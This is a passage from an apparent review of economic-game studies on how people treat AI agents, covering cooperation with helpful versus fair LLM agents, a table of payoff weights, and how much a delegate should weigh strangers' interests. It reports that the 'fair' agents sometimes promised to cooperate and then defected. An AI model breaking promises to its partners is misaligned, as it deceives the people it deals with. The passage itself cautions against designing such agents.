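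Liking a machine is also different from treating it well. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. They chatted with their partner before each choice and knew whether it was a person or a language-model agent. One kind of agent always tried to help, another was selfish, and a third balanced its own interest with the pair's while slightly favouring itself.

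Participants rated both the helpful and the fair agents as more likeable and trustworthy than human partners, but they cooperated with the helpful agents significantly less than with people, by about half a standard deviation. Only the fair agents received about as much cooperation as people did. Participants who met fair agents also expected the most cooperation from other participants, while those who met helpful agents were divided over whether others would return the help or exploit it. Participants seem to have formed a norm of cooperating with the fair agents but not with the helpful ones.

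Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises, as the fair agents did when they promised to cooperate and then defected. This does not show that breaking promises helps, because the three kinds of agent in the study also differed in other ways and the researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately. On that evidence, it would be risky to design agents that lie to their partners.

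### Who receives the machine's payoff

A program has no use for money, so a person who takes points from it in an experiment may harm nobody. But outside the laboratory, a machine usually acts for someone. When other drivers don't let an automated car merge, they may be delaying a passenger who is late for work.

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested how much this matters with 899 American decision-makers. Each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of them better for the decision-maker. Some had a human partner. Others had a machine partner, and what they were told about where its earnings would go varied. The λ in the table applies when the decision-maker has more than the partner. When decision-makers had less, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in any condition.

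| Partner | Who gets the partner's money | Generous choices | λ when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The partner | 30% | 0.53 |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24% | About 0.3 |
| Machine | The programmer | 24% | About 0.3 |
| Machine | The machine | 13% | About 0 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% | About 0 |
| Machine | No information | 14% | About 0 |

Most, but not all, of the concern returned when a person stood to gain. The remaining difference could matter in the Trust game, where the second player needs a λ of 0.43 to return cooperation. The average λ is above that for a human partner and below it for a machine that earns money for someone. Similarly, when Karpus and colleagues repeated their Trust game, participants still exploited an AI after learning that it earned money for an institution, though people may care less about an institution than about a person.

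People also seem to believe what suits them. Among decision-makers who were not told whether anyone received the machine's money, 42 per cent thought that nobody did, compared with 18 per cent of people who read the same instructions without playing. Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed 160 earlier experiments with machine partners and found that 132 had left this information out. Much of the evidence that people care little about machines may therefore come from people who assumed that nobody would lose money.

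The simplest lesson for designers is to show people whom the machine is acting for. A delivery robot that displays whose dinner it is carrying might get more help than one with a friendly face, though someone would have to test this outside economic games.

### Spending the user's payoff on strangers

An agent that acts for a user also raises a problem that the simulated agents did not, because unlike a generous person, it gives up what belongs to the user rather than to itself. An agent with a λ of 1 would give away $50 of the user's money so that a stranger could gain $51.

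There are good reasons for an agent to serve only its user. The user may never have agreed to be generous, and the experiments by Karpus and colleagues suggest that some strangers would take advantage of a generous machine. Users could also switch to a more selfish agent, as the simulated users in the previous section did when selfish instructions earned more.

But an agent with a λ of 0 would cost a stranger $500 to save its user $1, and few users would want that either. Participants in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment often gave up money for another person, so an agent that maximised only their earnings would act more selfishly than they do.

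Strict loyalty can also leave every user worse off. Suppose two users each choose an agent to play the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used. Two agents with a λ of 1 earn their users 70 points each, and two selfish agents earn them 30 each. If only one agent is selfish, its user gets 100 and the other user gets nothing. Choosing an agent is then a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original game, so delegation alone doesn't solve the dilemma.

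*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more encouraging results from an experiment with a collective-risk dilemma like the one in the previous section. Participants cooperated more, and groups succeeded more often, when artificial agents played on their behalf. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people.

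These results suggest that users will accept, and even choose, agents that contribute to a common goal. They are weaker evidence about gifts to strangers, because a contribution in this game also helps to protect the user's own money.

Kelley and Thibaut's distinction between the given and effective matrices offers a way to combine loyalty to a user with concern for others. An agent could act on its user's effective matrix, and so spend the user's money on others only as readily as the user would. Schwarting and colleagues suggest something similar, that a user could set an automated car's SVO. Selfish users would still choose selfish agents, so rules that bind every agent would have to set a minimum level of consideration for others, as traffic laws do for drivers.

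Users would also need to express their preferences accurately. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) identifies a difficulty with this. If users' instructions are right on average but vary widely, one group may contribute more than it needs to while another misses its target and loses everything.
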